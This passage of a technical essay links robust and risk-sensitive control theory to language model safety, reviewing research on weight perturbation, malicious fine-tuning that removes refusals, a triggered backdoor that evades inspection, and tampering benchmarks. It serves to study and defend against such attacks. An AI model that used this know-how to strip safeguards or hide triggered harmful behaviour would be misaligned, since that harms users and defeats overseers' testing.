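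Each of these controllers is also more cautious than the engineer asked for. The second achieves a gain of 1.17 when 1.25 would have been enough. Mixed H2/H-infinity design reduces this excess caution by using both norms. In one version, the engineer limits the H-infinity norm and looks for the controller with the lowest H2 norm within that limit. Among controllers of the form u = −kx, a limit of 1.25 gives k = 1.33, with an H2 norm only 2% above its minimum.

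*Mixed H2 and H∞ Performance Objectives II* (Doyle, Zhou and colleagues, 1994) treats a related problem in which white noise and a worst-case disturbance with limited power act on the plant together. The solution still keeps the worst-case gain within the chosen limit, and it becomes the ordinary H2 controller as that limit is relaxed. It is more complex, since estimating the state now requires solving three coupled equations.

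Conservatism can also come from using the same controller in every situation. In *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*, Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings (2025) solved the game for an opponent with a fixed total energy. When the plant starts near rest, the standard H-infinity controller is optimal. When it starts far away, the opponent's energy matters less, and the optimal controller approaches the one for a plant with no disturbance. The best response to a worst-case disturbance is therefore nonlinear even when the plant is linear.

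Another criticism is that the guarantee depends on how the disturbance is measured. A steady push of 0.3 never drives the particle out of the double well, but after about 11 time units its energy exceeds the safe limit and the guarantee no longer covers it. It is more dangerous to assume that a larger energy threshold means more protection against a steady push. The same push drives the particle out of the wider and higher double well, even though that well has a larger threshold. An engineer who expects long, weak pushes should limit the disturbance's amplitude rather than its energy, and Seiler and colleagues note that the search for storage functions works in much the same way for other measures of size.

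The guarantee also requires a model of the plant. Under the small-gain theorem, the model can be wrong, but only within a limit that the engineer has to establish separately, by measurement or from physical knowledge. If the engineer assumed that the sloshing in the lightly damped boat had a gain below 0.1 and it is actually 0.2, the boat may become unstable even without a push from outside. Zames showed that the less precisely engineers know the plant, the less any feedback can suppress disturbances.

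## Risk-sensitive control as a link between the two

An engineer who designs for random noise usually minimizes the average cost, and one who designs against an adversary minimizes the largest. Risk-sensitive control minimizes the expected exponential of a cost, which lies between the two. The usual form is

risk-sensitive cost = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)]

where C is the cost of a run, E is the average over the noise, and θ > 0 sets how heavily large losses count. The logarithm and the division by θ put the answer back into units of cost.

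Suppose a run has a cost of 100 with probability 1% and no cost otherwise, so its average cost is 1. Its risk-sensitive cost is about 1.7 at θ = 0.01, 3.1 at θ = 0.02 and 54 at θ = 0.1, and it approaches 100 as θ grows. An engineer minimizing the risk-sensitive cost at θ = 0.02 would therefore choose a certain cost of 2 over this gamble, even though the gamble has a lower average cost.

In *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, Biswas and Borkar (2023) give two reasons for using the exponential of the cost. It equals a weighted sum of all powers of the cost, so its average depends on the cost's fluctuations as well as its mean. It also lets engineers work out the best plan one step at a time, starting from the end. Doing this is a problem with criteria that add a variance penalty to the mean.

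### A maximum over altered models

Engineers calculate the risk-sensitive cost from a single probability distribution P, which describes the noise they expect. But the result also limits the average cost under other distributions. Suppose the disturbances actually follow a distribution Q, perhaps because an adversary has interfered. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P is

R(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q/P)]

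This is the average, under Q, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under Q to its probability under P. It is measured in nats, and it is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise.

Dupuis and colleagues base their analysis on a duality between relative entropy and expected exponentials, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let Q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(θC), then rescales so that the total is 1:

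Q* = P exp(θC) / E_P[exp(θC)]

Taking logarithms gives ln(Q/Q*) = ln(Q/P) − θC + ln E_P[exp(θC)]. Averaging both sides under Q turns this into

R(Q‖Q*) = R(Q‖P) − θE_Q[C] + ln E_P[exp(θC)]

The left side is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. Rearranging and dividing by θ therefore gives

(1/θ) ln E_P[exp(θC)] = the maximum over Q of { E_Q[C] − R(Q‖P)/θ }

The risk-sensitive cost is thus the highest average cost that an imaginary opponent could cause by altering the noise, after subtracting a penalty of 1/θ for each nat. In the gamble at θ = 0.02, the opponent does best by raising the chance of the large loss from 1% to 6.9%. This raises the average cost to 6.9, and subtracting the penalty of 3.8 leaves the 3.1 calculated above.

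A maximum is at least as large as the value for any particular Q, so

E_Q[C] ≤ risk-sensitive cost + R(Q‖P)/θ

The engineer does the calculation under P, and the bound holds for every Q, including one an adversary chooses. The bound loosens in proportion to the divergence of Q from P, measured in nats. Raising θ makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so the best θ depends on how large a divergence the adversary can cause. The bound limits only the average cost under Q, and a single run may have a much higher cost.

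### From random noise to the H-infinity game

For a system with continuous Gaussian noise, the altered models are those with an extra push w added to the drift. During a short step Δt, the noise moves the state by a random amount with variance εΔt, and the push shifts the center of this bell curve by wΔt. Shifting a bell curve of variance s² by a distance m costs m²/(2s²) nats, which here comes to |w|²Δt/(2ε). Adding up the steps gives

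R = (1/2ε) E ∫ |w|² dt

The relative entropy is therefore the adversary's energy, in the units of the action, divided by ε. In the double well at ε = 0.025, the energy threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 20 nats, and the escape rate has the exponential factor exp(−20).

Now let the cost be the output energy ∫|z|² dt and set θ = 1/(2γ²ε). The duality becomes

2γ²ε ln E[exp(∫|z|² dt / 2γ²ε)] = the maximum over w of E ∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt

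The right side is the payoff of the H-infinity game, except that some random noise still acts on the system. The controller minimizes this quantity. As ε goes to zero, the noise disappears, but the opponent still acts on the system.

The opponent remains in the limit only because θ increases as the noise weakens. With θ fixed, the limit would be the cost of a run without disturbances. Fleming (2006), in *Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control and Differential Games*, explains the difference with a static problem. A plain worst-case design treats all disturbances as equally likely, which Fleming calls ultraconservative. If the probabilities of unusual disturbances shrink exponentially as θ grows, the limit is a milder worst case, in which the opponent is penalized for choosing an unlikely disturbance. For Gaussian noise, this penalty is the energy of the push. The opponent in the limiting game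 also knows the controller's current move before choosing a push, although this makes no difference if the controller cannot affect how strongly disturbances act.

Jacobson (1973) introduced the risk-sensitive criterion for linear systems with Gaussian noise and showed that the problem is equivalent to a game without noise. Glover and Doyle (1988) connected the criterion to H-infinity control. Fleming and McEneaney (1995) studied it over an infinite time horizon, including the weak-noise limit, for systems that need not be linear.

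Jacobson's equivalence is easy to see for the particle on flat ground. With noise of strength ε added, the controller that minimizes the long-run risk-sensitive cost is the H-infinity controller from before, u = −Xx with X = γ/√(γ² − 1), whatever the noise strength. It guarantees that

average output power ≤ γ² × average disturbance power + εX

where the last term allows for the noise.

The controller that minimizes the average cost, u = −x, has an H-infinity norm of 1.41. With γ = 1.25, its expected exponential becomes infinite after about five time units, even though its average cost is only ε per time unit. Runs too rare to affect the ordinary average make the exponential average infinite. For controllers of the form u = −kx, the long-run risk-sensitive cost is finite only if γ is at least the H-infinity norm. An average over random noise can therefore show whether a controller meets a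 worst-case limit.

### The price of a rare event

Suppose an event has probability p under the noise and an adversary wants to raise it to q. The cheapest way is to leave the relative odds of the outcomes within the event unchanged, and likewise for those outside it, which costs

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats

Making the event certain costs −ln p.

| Probability under the noise | Nats to make it certain | Probability for 1 nat | Probability for 5 nats |
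|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 22% | 80% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 9.5% | 41% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 5.9% | 27% |

Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes 13.8 nats. One nat, about a fourteenth of that, makes the event about 95,000 times as likely, which raises its probability to about 9.5%. An adversary who forces the event in a random 9.5% of runs uses 13.8 nats in each of them, or 1.31 per run on average. The randomness about which runs these are lowers the requirement by 0.31 nats, to 1 nat per run.

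The table also shows that a tiny failure probability provides little protection against an adversary who can reshape the noise freely. Reducing the probability from one in a million to one in a billion adds only 6.9 nats to what the adversary needs to make failure certain. It lowers the failure probability the adversary can reach with one nat from 9.5% to 5.9%.

Many attackers can't reshape the noise and can only choose among its results. In best-of-n selection, somebody draws n random outputs from a model, scores them and keeps the best. Let U be the share of ordinary outputs that score lower than a given one. Selection multiplies the probability density of that output by nU^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws all have to score lower. The average of ln U for the winning output is −1/n, so the relative entropy is

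R = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 3.6 for the best of 100. The formula assumes that no two outputs get the same score. If ties are possible and broken at random, the actual value is lower.

Selection is a very inefficient way to make a rare event likely. Taking the best of six samples uses 0.96 nats of relative entropy but raises a one-in-a-million event to only about six in a million. The most efficient use of one nat would raise it to 9.5%. Taking the best of a million samples raises it to 63% but uses 12.8 nats. A bound based on relative entropy alone would therefore greatly overestimate what an attacker can do by selecting from a few samples.

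Altered distributions also help measure how rare an event is. In importance sampling, which Fleming also discusses, engineers simulate a system under noise that pushes it toward failure, then weight each result by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. For example, noise crosses the flat boundary 5σ away with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Measuring that probability to within 10% takes about 350 million ordinary samples, but only about 570 weighted samples if the engineer centers the noise on the boundary.

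In principle, a perfect choice of altered noise eliminates the sampling error, but finding it requires already knowing the answer. Fleming describes a method by Dupuis and Wang that finds a nearly optimal choice from approximate solutions of the game. The imaginary adversary's strategy thus helps to measure how often random noise causes a failure.

### Counting early exits

The mean escape time can be very long even when an early escape is likely. In the double well at ε = 0.025, a particle that starts at x = 0.1, near the hilltop, has about a 38% chance of reaching the hilltop before it returns to the valley floor, usually within a few time units. The mean time to reach the hilltop is still nearly 700 million time units, because the runs that return to the floor last about 1.1 billion on average. An adversary needs an energy of only 0.01 to push the particle from x = 0.1 to the hilltop.

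A risk-sensitive alternative is to minimize E[exp(−cτ)], where τ is the escape time and c sets how early an escape must be to count heavily. With c = 0.01, this quantity is about 0.37 for the particle near the hilltop and about 10⁻⁷ for a particle on the valley floor, even though their mean escape times differ by less than a factor of two.

McEneaney and Dupuis (1994), in *A risk-sensitive escape criterion and robust limit*, proposed a criterion of this type to avoid difficulties with the two usual ones, mean escape time and the probability of escape within a fixed period. They found that its limit is a game in which an opponent tries to push the system out. Befekadu and Antsaklis (2014), in *On the risk-sensitive escape control for diffusion processes*, write the criterion with c = θ/ε, for which the duality gives

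−ε ln E[exp(−θτ/ε)] = the minimum over w of E{ ½ ∫ |w|² dt + θτ }

The integral runs until the system escapes. The opponent tries to force an early escape, but the energy it uses adds to the integral, which the controller tries to maximize.

Let J be the value of this game without noise. An adversary who uses energy B cannot get the total below J, so B + θτ ≥ J, and therefore

τ ≥ (J − B)/θ

In the double well with θ = 0.1, J is about 0.77 for a particle that starts on the valley floor. An adversary with an energy of 0.58, above the escape threshold, still needs at least 1.9 time units to get the particle out. This delay could matter if operators need time to notice an attack and respond. Mean escape time gives no such bound, since a few very long runs can keep the mean high despite many early escapes.

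Befekadu and Antsaklis also derive a bound for an adversary with limited amplitude. If the push never exceeds A, its energy up to the escape time τ is at most ½A²τ, which gives τ ≥ J/(½A² + θ). For a push of up to 0.4 in the double well, the best choice of θ guarantees that the system stays inside for at least about 6.25 time units, while the fastest actual escape takes about 17. They treat the push as an error in the model, so the same formula shows how large an error the system can tolerate and still stay inside for a required time.

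Dupuis and McEneaney developed these criteria further in *Risk-sensitive and robust escape criteria* (1997), using partial differential equations. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Escape Control for Degenerate Diffusion Processes* (2001), Boué and Dupuis extended the result to systems in which noise may act in only some directions. They also showed that a nearly optimal strategy for the noise-free game against an adversary can be used to build a nearly optimal controller when the random noise is weak, so an engineer can solve the adversarial problem first.

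*An escape time criterion for queueing networks* (Atar, Dupuis and Shwartz, 2003) applies the idea to networks in which servers choose which queue to work on. The system escapes when the queues get too long, for example when a buffer overflows and loses data. In the limiting game, one player assigns the servers and the other changes the rates at which customers arrive and get served, with a larger penalty for less likely rates. For a single server with many queues, and a large enough weight on early overflows, the paper gives an explicit solution. It divides the possible combinations of queue lengths into regions, and in each region the server gives priority to one queue.

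A decision maker who cares only about avoiding escape can act with the same caution as one who distrusts the model. *An escape time interpretation of robust control* (Cho and Kasa, 2014) considers a decision maker who knows the model and incurs a loss only if the state rises above a critical threshold. This decision maker can still find the best policy by solving a standard robust control problem. Cho and Kasa argue that this objective often describes how governments and central banks manage the economy more realistically than one that also counts losses in normal times.

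### Rewarding late exits

The protection disappears if the criterion gives extra weight to late exits. Criens and Fuchs (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exit-Time Control for Stochastic Differential Equations with Path-Dependent Coefficients*, study a controller that maximizes E[exp(g(τ)/ε)], where the reward g increases with the exit time τ. In the weak-noise limit, they get a control problem with no opponent.

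The duality explains why. The logarithm of an expected exponential is always a maximum over altered noise. A controller that minimizes E[exp(−θτ/ε)] works against this maximum, so the altered noise acts as an opponent. Criens and Fuchs's controller is also maximizing, so a single player can choose both the control and the most helpful noise:

limiting value = the maximum over controls and pushes of { g(τ) − ½ ∫ |w|² dt }

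In the paper's worked example, a particle starts at 0 and has to stay between −1 and 1, and the reward rises with the escape time until time 1. The drift pushes the particle to the right, and grows stronger the longer the particle has spent there. The controller can choose how strong this effect is, within limits. Without noise, even the best control keeps the particle inside only until time 0.88. The criterion's limiting value is 0.989, because a helpful push with a penalty of 0.011 would keep the particle inside until time 1. At ε = 0.001, the chance of noise supplying such a push is very roughly exp(−11), or about 2 in 100,000. The criterion gives late exits so much weight that these rare runs determine its value, although an adversary would have no reason to provide the helpful push.

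Biswas and Borkar also distinguish risk-averse from risk-seeking versions of the exponential criterion. They warn that, under this criterion, maximizing a reward is not equivalent to minimizing its negative as a cost.

*Exit time risk-sensitive control for systems of cooperative agents* (Dupuis, Laschos and Ramanan, 2017) considers a central controller who pays many agents to change their behavior, such as households that let it manage some of their energy use. Under a condition on these payments, one can work out the controller's best response to each possible disturbance in advance and include it in the cost. The game between the controller and the disturbance then becomes an ordinary control problem with one player and no randomness, which is often much easier to solve.

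### Disturbances that the noise model rules out

No matter how small the risk-sensitive cost is, the bound on the average cost under Q is useful only if the relative entropy R(Q‖P) is finite. The relative entropy is infinite if an adversary can do something that has probability zero under the noise model. For example, continuous noise can never make the state jump, so a sudden kick of length 1 in the double well has infinite relative entropy, even though it is enough to move the particle from the valley floor to the hilltop.

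Even a small error in the noise strength has the same effect. If the random pushes are 10% larger than in the model, the relative entropy is about 0.0097 nats per time step, or 9,700 nats for a simulation with a million steps. In continuous time the number of steps is unlimited, so the total is infinite. Dupuis and colleagues point out that a risk-sensitive design based on this kind of noise protects against errors in the drift but not in the noise strength.

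They suggest a richer noise model, in which the strength switches at random between a low and a high level. Under this model, noise that stays at one level throughout has a positive probability, so its relative entropy is finite. If the model switches at a rate η, staying at the starting level for a time T contributes ηT nats to the relative entropy, so the bound weakens as T grows.

Language models have a similar problem. If the noise model covers only the randomness in how a model picks each next word, any change to the prompt has probability zero, so the bound doesn't cover jailbreaks. Adding random typing to the noise model makes the relative entropy of an attack finite but very large. If the noise model picks each character at random from 95 possibilities, an attack that adds 50 chosen characters has a relative entropy of about 228 nats. Ruling out such an attack through relative entropy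 alone would require the probability of failure under random typing to be far below 10⁻⁹⁹, which no amount of testing could establish.

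## Random noise, ordinary fine-tuning and malicious fine-tuning of weights

Anyone can download an open-weight language model and change its weights, so researchers can compare the effects of moving them in random and chosen directions. They move the weights a known distance, give the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and measure its attack success rate, the share of requests it complies with. Models still refuse harmful requests after large random changes, but a few steps of training on certain examples can remove most of these refusals.

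### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how changes to the weights of four open chat models affected their safety. The models were LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with seven or eight billion weights. For each model, they drew a random direction and scaled it so that each layer changed in proportion to the length of its weight vector. They moved the model along this direction in small steps, up to half the length of the weights either way. At each step, they gave it 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test collection, and used a program to count the answers that contained typical refusal phrases.

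All four models kept refusing throughout a region around their original weights, which Peng and colleagues named the safety basin, then stopped almost at once beyond its edge. They found the basin surprising because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily that even small random changes to the weights might have done the same. The models still wrote fluently where the attack success rate was high, so the lack of refusal phrases was not just a sign of broken models writing nonsense. Other ways of judging harm also showed a basin.

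To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate in percent)

The average covers changes of up to half the weights' length in three random directions and leaves out points where the model complies with everything, so it measures the depth of the basin more than its width. LLaMA2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73.

They then trained both models on ten harmful examples and tested them on 520 requests. LLaMA2's attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 85.2%, and Vicuna's from 2.5% to 89.2%. LLaMA2, which had the higher VISAGE score, did slightly better, and Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that VISAGE measures the risk from fine-tuning. But a four-point gap between two models is weak evidence, and neither model kept much of its safety. When they trained the models on a mix of 100 safe and 100 harmful examples, both attack success rates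 were below 2%, because the weights never left the basin.

Random changes can also help the defender. Some jailbreak prompts that worked on LLaMA2 failed after Peng and colleagues slightly changed its weights at random, probably because an attacker had tuned those prompts to the original weights. The LLaMA2 test used only six prompts, four of which worked on the unchanged model, but Vicuna showed a similar effect. An attacker who expected this defense could look for prompts that work on many slightly different copies of the model.

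### Five directions at equal length

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared changing a model's weights in random directions with changing them in chosen ones. The tests covered refusals, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Every direction was scaled to the same length, so that any differences came from direction alone.

The random directions gave such similar results that Chen and colleagues call the shape of the results the "most-case" landscape. Refusals and the other abilities all had basins. Scores barely changed inside a basin and collapsed outside it. Peng and colleagues had instead found that abilities decline gradually. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how abilities were scored, because the probability a model assigns to a correct answer can fall smoothly while the model's answer stays the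 same.

Chen and colleagues concluded from 100,000 samples, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of random directions leave the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B fully intact at σ = 0.01, where σ is the standard deviation of the change to each weight. The reported σ is probably ten times too large. In their tests along a random direction, the refusal score stays perfect only up to σ = 0.001, and the coding score is zero from 0.006 onward. The appendix that reports this σ also gives a noise level of 0.03 where the main text has 0.003.

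Even with the correct σ, sampling can't rule out a dangerous direction. If all 100,000 samples had been safe, the method would have shown only that about 99.995% of directions are safe. In billions of dimensions, the directions that lead to a nearby boundary can make up far less than the remaining 0.005%.

Chen and colleagues used the model's gradients to search for the weight change of a given length that does the most damage. All the abilities they tested had already collapsed at the shortest distance they plotted, so the experiment gives only an upper limit on the distance an adversary using this search needs.

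Few real adversaries would want this direction, because a model that has lost all its abilities can't help anyone build a weapon. An attacker who wants useful harmful answers has to remove the model's refusals while keeping its other abilities. This extra condition can only increase the distance needed, so the worst-case landscape makes a useful attack look closer than it is.

Chen and colleagues also measured the directions in which three real training runs had moved Qwen2.5-7B. The first was the developer's further training on data similar to the original. The second was one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The third was ten steps of malicious fine-tuning on AdvBench.

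| Direction | Refusals | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Intact over a wide range | Intact over a wide range |
| Developer's further training | Much like random | Much like random |
| Alpaca | Narrower safe range | Narrower safe range |
| Malicious fine-tuning | Collapse quickly | Intact |
| Worst found by search | Collapse at the shortest distance plotted | Collapse at the shortest distance plotted |

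Malicious fine-tuning is therefore much more selective than the worst direction. However, stretching a short training run to the common length takes it far past the point where training stopped, so the comparison shows which directions are dangerous but not how much harm each run actually did.

The method also helps explain a result by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Chen and colleagues calculated the training directions for insecure code and for secure code written for the same tasks. The model stayed safe over a much narrower range in the insecure direction, but it kept its general knowledge about equally well in both. Training on insecure code can therefore take a model out of its safety basin without making it less capable.

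Larger models have wider basins, and Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B version's. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models should be more robust to fine-tuning and jailbreaks. This doesn't follow from the measurement alone, because a basin can widen in nearly every random direction while its closest edge stays just as close.

### How little the smoothing bound covers

Chen and colleagues also apply the theorem behind randomized smoothing to weights. Suppose an operator adds fresh noise with σ = 0.003 to every weight before the model answers, and the noisy model behaves safely 90% of the time. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, a change of length δ in the weights leaves

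probability of safe behavior ≥ Φ(1.28 − δ/0.003)

This guarantee falls to 50% at δ = 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so the noise typically has length 0.003 × √(7.6 billion), or about 260. The model therefore withstands noise about 68,000 times as long as the longest adversarially chosen change for which the bound guarantees safe behavior at least half the time.

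Chen and colleagues also measured how far several real changes had moved the weights:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length |
|---|---|
| Guarantee falls to 50% | 0.0038 |
| Malicious fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Return to the base model | 26 |
| Developer's further training | 152 |
| Typical noise with σ = 0.003 | 260 |

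All the real changes are far outside the guarantee. Even for the shortest change, the guaranteed probability of safe behavior is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Covering that change with the same σ would require a noisy model that fails less than once in 10¹²³ answers, which no test could establish. An operator could instead raise σ to 0.055 and keep the 90% requirement, but the model's coding score is already zero at σ = 0.006.

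The method is also practical only for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights can leave the noise out.

A bound this loose doesn't mean that every longer change is harmful. Chen and colleagues point out that most of the fine-tuning runs they measured were shorter than typical noise, and argue that ordinary fine-tuning therefore stays inside the basin and preserves earlier abilities. But length alone can't show that a change is safe, because by this standard the malicious run would be the safest of all. (They don't give a harm rate for that run at its actual length of 0.071.)

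The model's weights are a distance of only 26 from those of the base model, the version from before instruction and safety training. Moving them that far toward the base model undoes all of this training, while random noise ten times as large leaves most refusals intact.

Resistance to noise may still help against ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained a model of 127 million weights, adding noise to the weights at each step, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Its prediction error on ordinary web text rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model trained without noise. The experiment measured forgetting, not refusals, and the model was tiny by current standards.

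### Harm rates after fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report the best-known measurements of actual harm in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harm rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

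| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary instruction collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

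The starting rates differ because each test used the system prompt from its training dataset. Later papers sometimes mix up these numbers. For example, Chen and colleagues attribute the rise from 5.5% to 31.8% to Llama-2, but that result is for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the same attack on Llama-2 took five training steps. Those ten examples damaged safety much more than a full pass through the benign Alpaca dataset. But ordinary fine-tuning also did harm that a random change to the weights of similar size almost certainly would not have done, so it can't be treated as another kind of noise.

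When Qi and colleagues added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones in the training data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Peng and colleagues found rates below 2% with a similar mixture, though the models, training length and scoring all differed.

Testing a model after fine-tuning doesn't reliably catch deliberate tampering. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave badly only when a request contained a secret trigger. Its harm rate was 4.2% on test requests without the trigger and 63.3% on the same requests with it. An inspector who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model was almost as safe as the original.

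### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training on harmless data can erode safety. A network trained on new material tends to forget some of what it learned earlier, including its safety training. Being helpful is also in tension with refusing, and training on ordinary instruction data rewards only helpfulness. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make each update larger or less stable, generally led to more harm.

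Neither reason explains why training on something like mathematics would move the weights in one of the few directions that affect refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a geometric explanation. They start from an approximation for small changes Δ in the weights:

loss of safety ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The matrix F measures how much the model's answers to safety-related requests change when its weights move in each direction. Springer and colleagues argue that F is large in only a few directions. They cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing similar shares of other weights left its abilities intact.

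Very little of the length of random noise lies in so few directions. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of Qwen2.5-7B's 7.6 billion directions matter for safety. Noise of length 260 then has a component of only about 0.09 in those directions, not much more than the total length of the malicious update. Noise can therefore be thousands of times as long as a malicious update without doing more damage.

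One might expect harmless training to miss these directions too. Springer and colleagues agree that it may miss them at first, but show that it can curve into them later. As the weights move, the training gradient changes, and it may start to point partly in a sensitive direction. If this part of the gradient grows at a steady rate γ, the weights have moved ½γt² in that direction after training for a time t. With a sensitivity of λ, the loss of safety is

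½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Training for twice as long then does 16 times as much damage. If the weights took independent random steps instead, the average damage would only double. This could explain why a model seems unaffected by fine-tuning for a while and then loses its safety quite suddenly.

Springer and colleagues prove that the damage grows at least this fast, up to a constant factor, early in training and close to the original weights. They call the loss of safety inevitable under their conditions, which include that the training task bends the path toward the sensitive directions. Whether it does, and how strongly, depends on the model and the data. The fourth-power growth can't continue indefinitely, and Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through Alpaca didn't necessarily raise the harm rate further.

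*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested a rival explanation, that the damage comes from a small number of training examples whose gradients conflict directly with safety. Training on harmless examples with the strongest conflict, on those with the weakest, and on a random selection all damaged safety to a comparable degree. Finding and removing the worst examples is therefore unlikely to be enough to protect a model.

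*When Safety Routing Breaks* traces the damage from harmless fine-tuning to late layers of the network. The model still represents safety-relevant features of a request, but these no longer reliably lead to a refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples and found that the internal directions associated with refusal had themselves shifted, which ordinary forgetting doesn't fully explain. Harmless and malicious training may therefore damage safety in different ways, although the two papers measured different things.

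### Constraining the direction of training

If a few directions cause most of the damage, a developer could try to keep training away from them. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its base version. Llama-2 stayed safe under weight changes 13 times as large along this direction as along a harmful one. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. The paper calls this long, thin region of safe weights a narrow safety basin.

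Their method, AsFT, splits each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it. It then adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = task loss + λ × (length of the perpendicular part)²

λ sets the penalty's strength, and values between 0.1 and 10 worked well. The method penalizes the whole perpendicular part because nobody knows in advance which harmful direction the training data will push toward.

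In the main test, Llama-2 learned to classify news stories from 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, it gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests. Yang and colleagues reduced this to 4.0% with the same accuracy on the news task. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 73.6% to 15.2%.

It is less clear that these gains come from the choice of direction. Nearly every possible update is almost perpendicular to any single direction, so the penalty may work largely by keeping the whole update short. Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing only the part along the alignment direction, which didn't reduce harm. But that penalty doesn't limit most of the update, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of length. Penalizing the update's total length would have been a better test.

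AsFT also works only if the defender controls the training, as in a commercial fine-tuning service. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train without the penalty.

### Budgets in steps and tokens

Researchers usually measure how well released weights resist tampering by how many training steps, or how many tokens (words or word fragments) of the attacker's training data, their protection withstands.

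These budgets don't limit how far the weights move. Chen and colleagues found that roughly tripling the learning rate on Alpaca made the total weight change about 13 times as large. A defense tested for 1,000 steps at one learning rate may therefore fail much sooner at another.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers introducing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best result in other researchers' tests was only several hundred.

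To measure resistance more consistently, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with published defenses. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some models appeared very harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous, as also happened along the worst-case direction that Chen and colleagues found.

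All 21 models failed against at least one attack, with worst-case scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards specific and convincing harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues found that current defenses of this kind largely fail once the attacker searches over settings. An attacker who can do one training run can usually do 40. The finding supports the warning by Carlini and colleagues against relying on tests with small budgets.

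These defenses try to make refusals hard to remove, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing from the data documents about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities.

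The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Other researchers had undone earlier defenses within several hundred steps or fewer. Ordinary training on encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. A short update can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned, so the attacker has to teach the model that knowledge.

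Even 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than 0.1% as much data as the model's original training. A well-funded adversary like the one Wallace and colleagues imagine could train for far longer, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test how much training would fully restore the knowledge.

An attacker may also not need to restore the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

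A budget in training steps also doesn't cover attackers who do no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used two such methods that need little compute on models built to resist fine-tuning, and raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. On one defended model, a randomly chosen attack setting succeeded on 4% of requests, while the setting that had worked best on a separate set of requests succeeded on 58%.

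## Random variation, repeated sampling and optimized prompts

Attackers who can't change a model's weights can still send it the same request again and again. Suppose a certain harmful request gets a harmful answer with probability p each time somebody sends it, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

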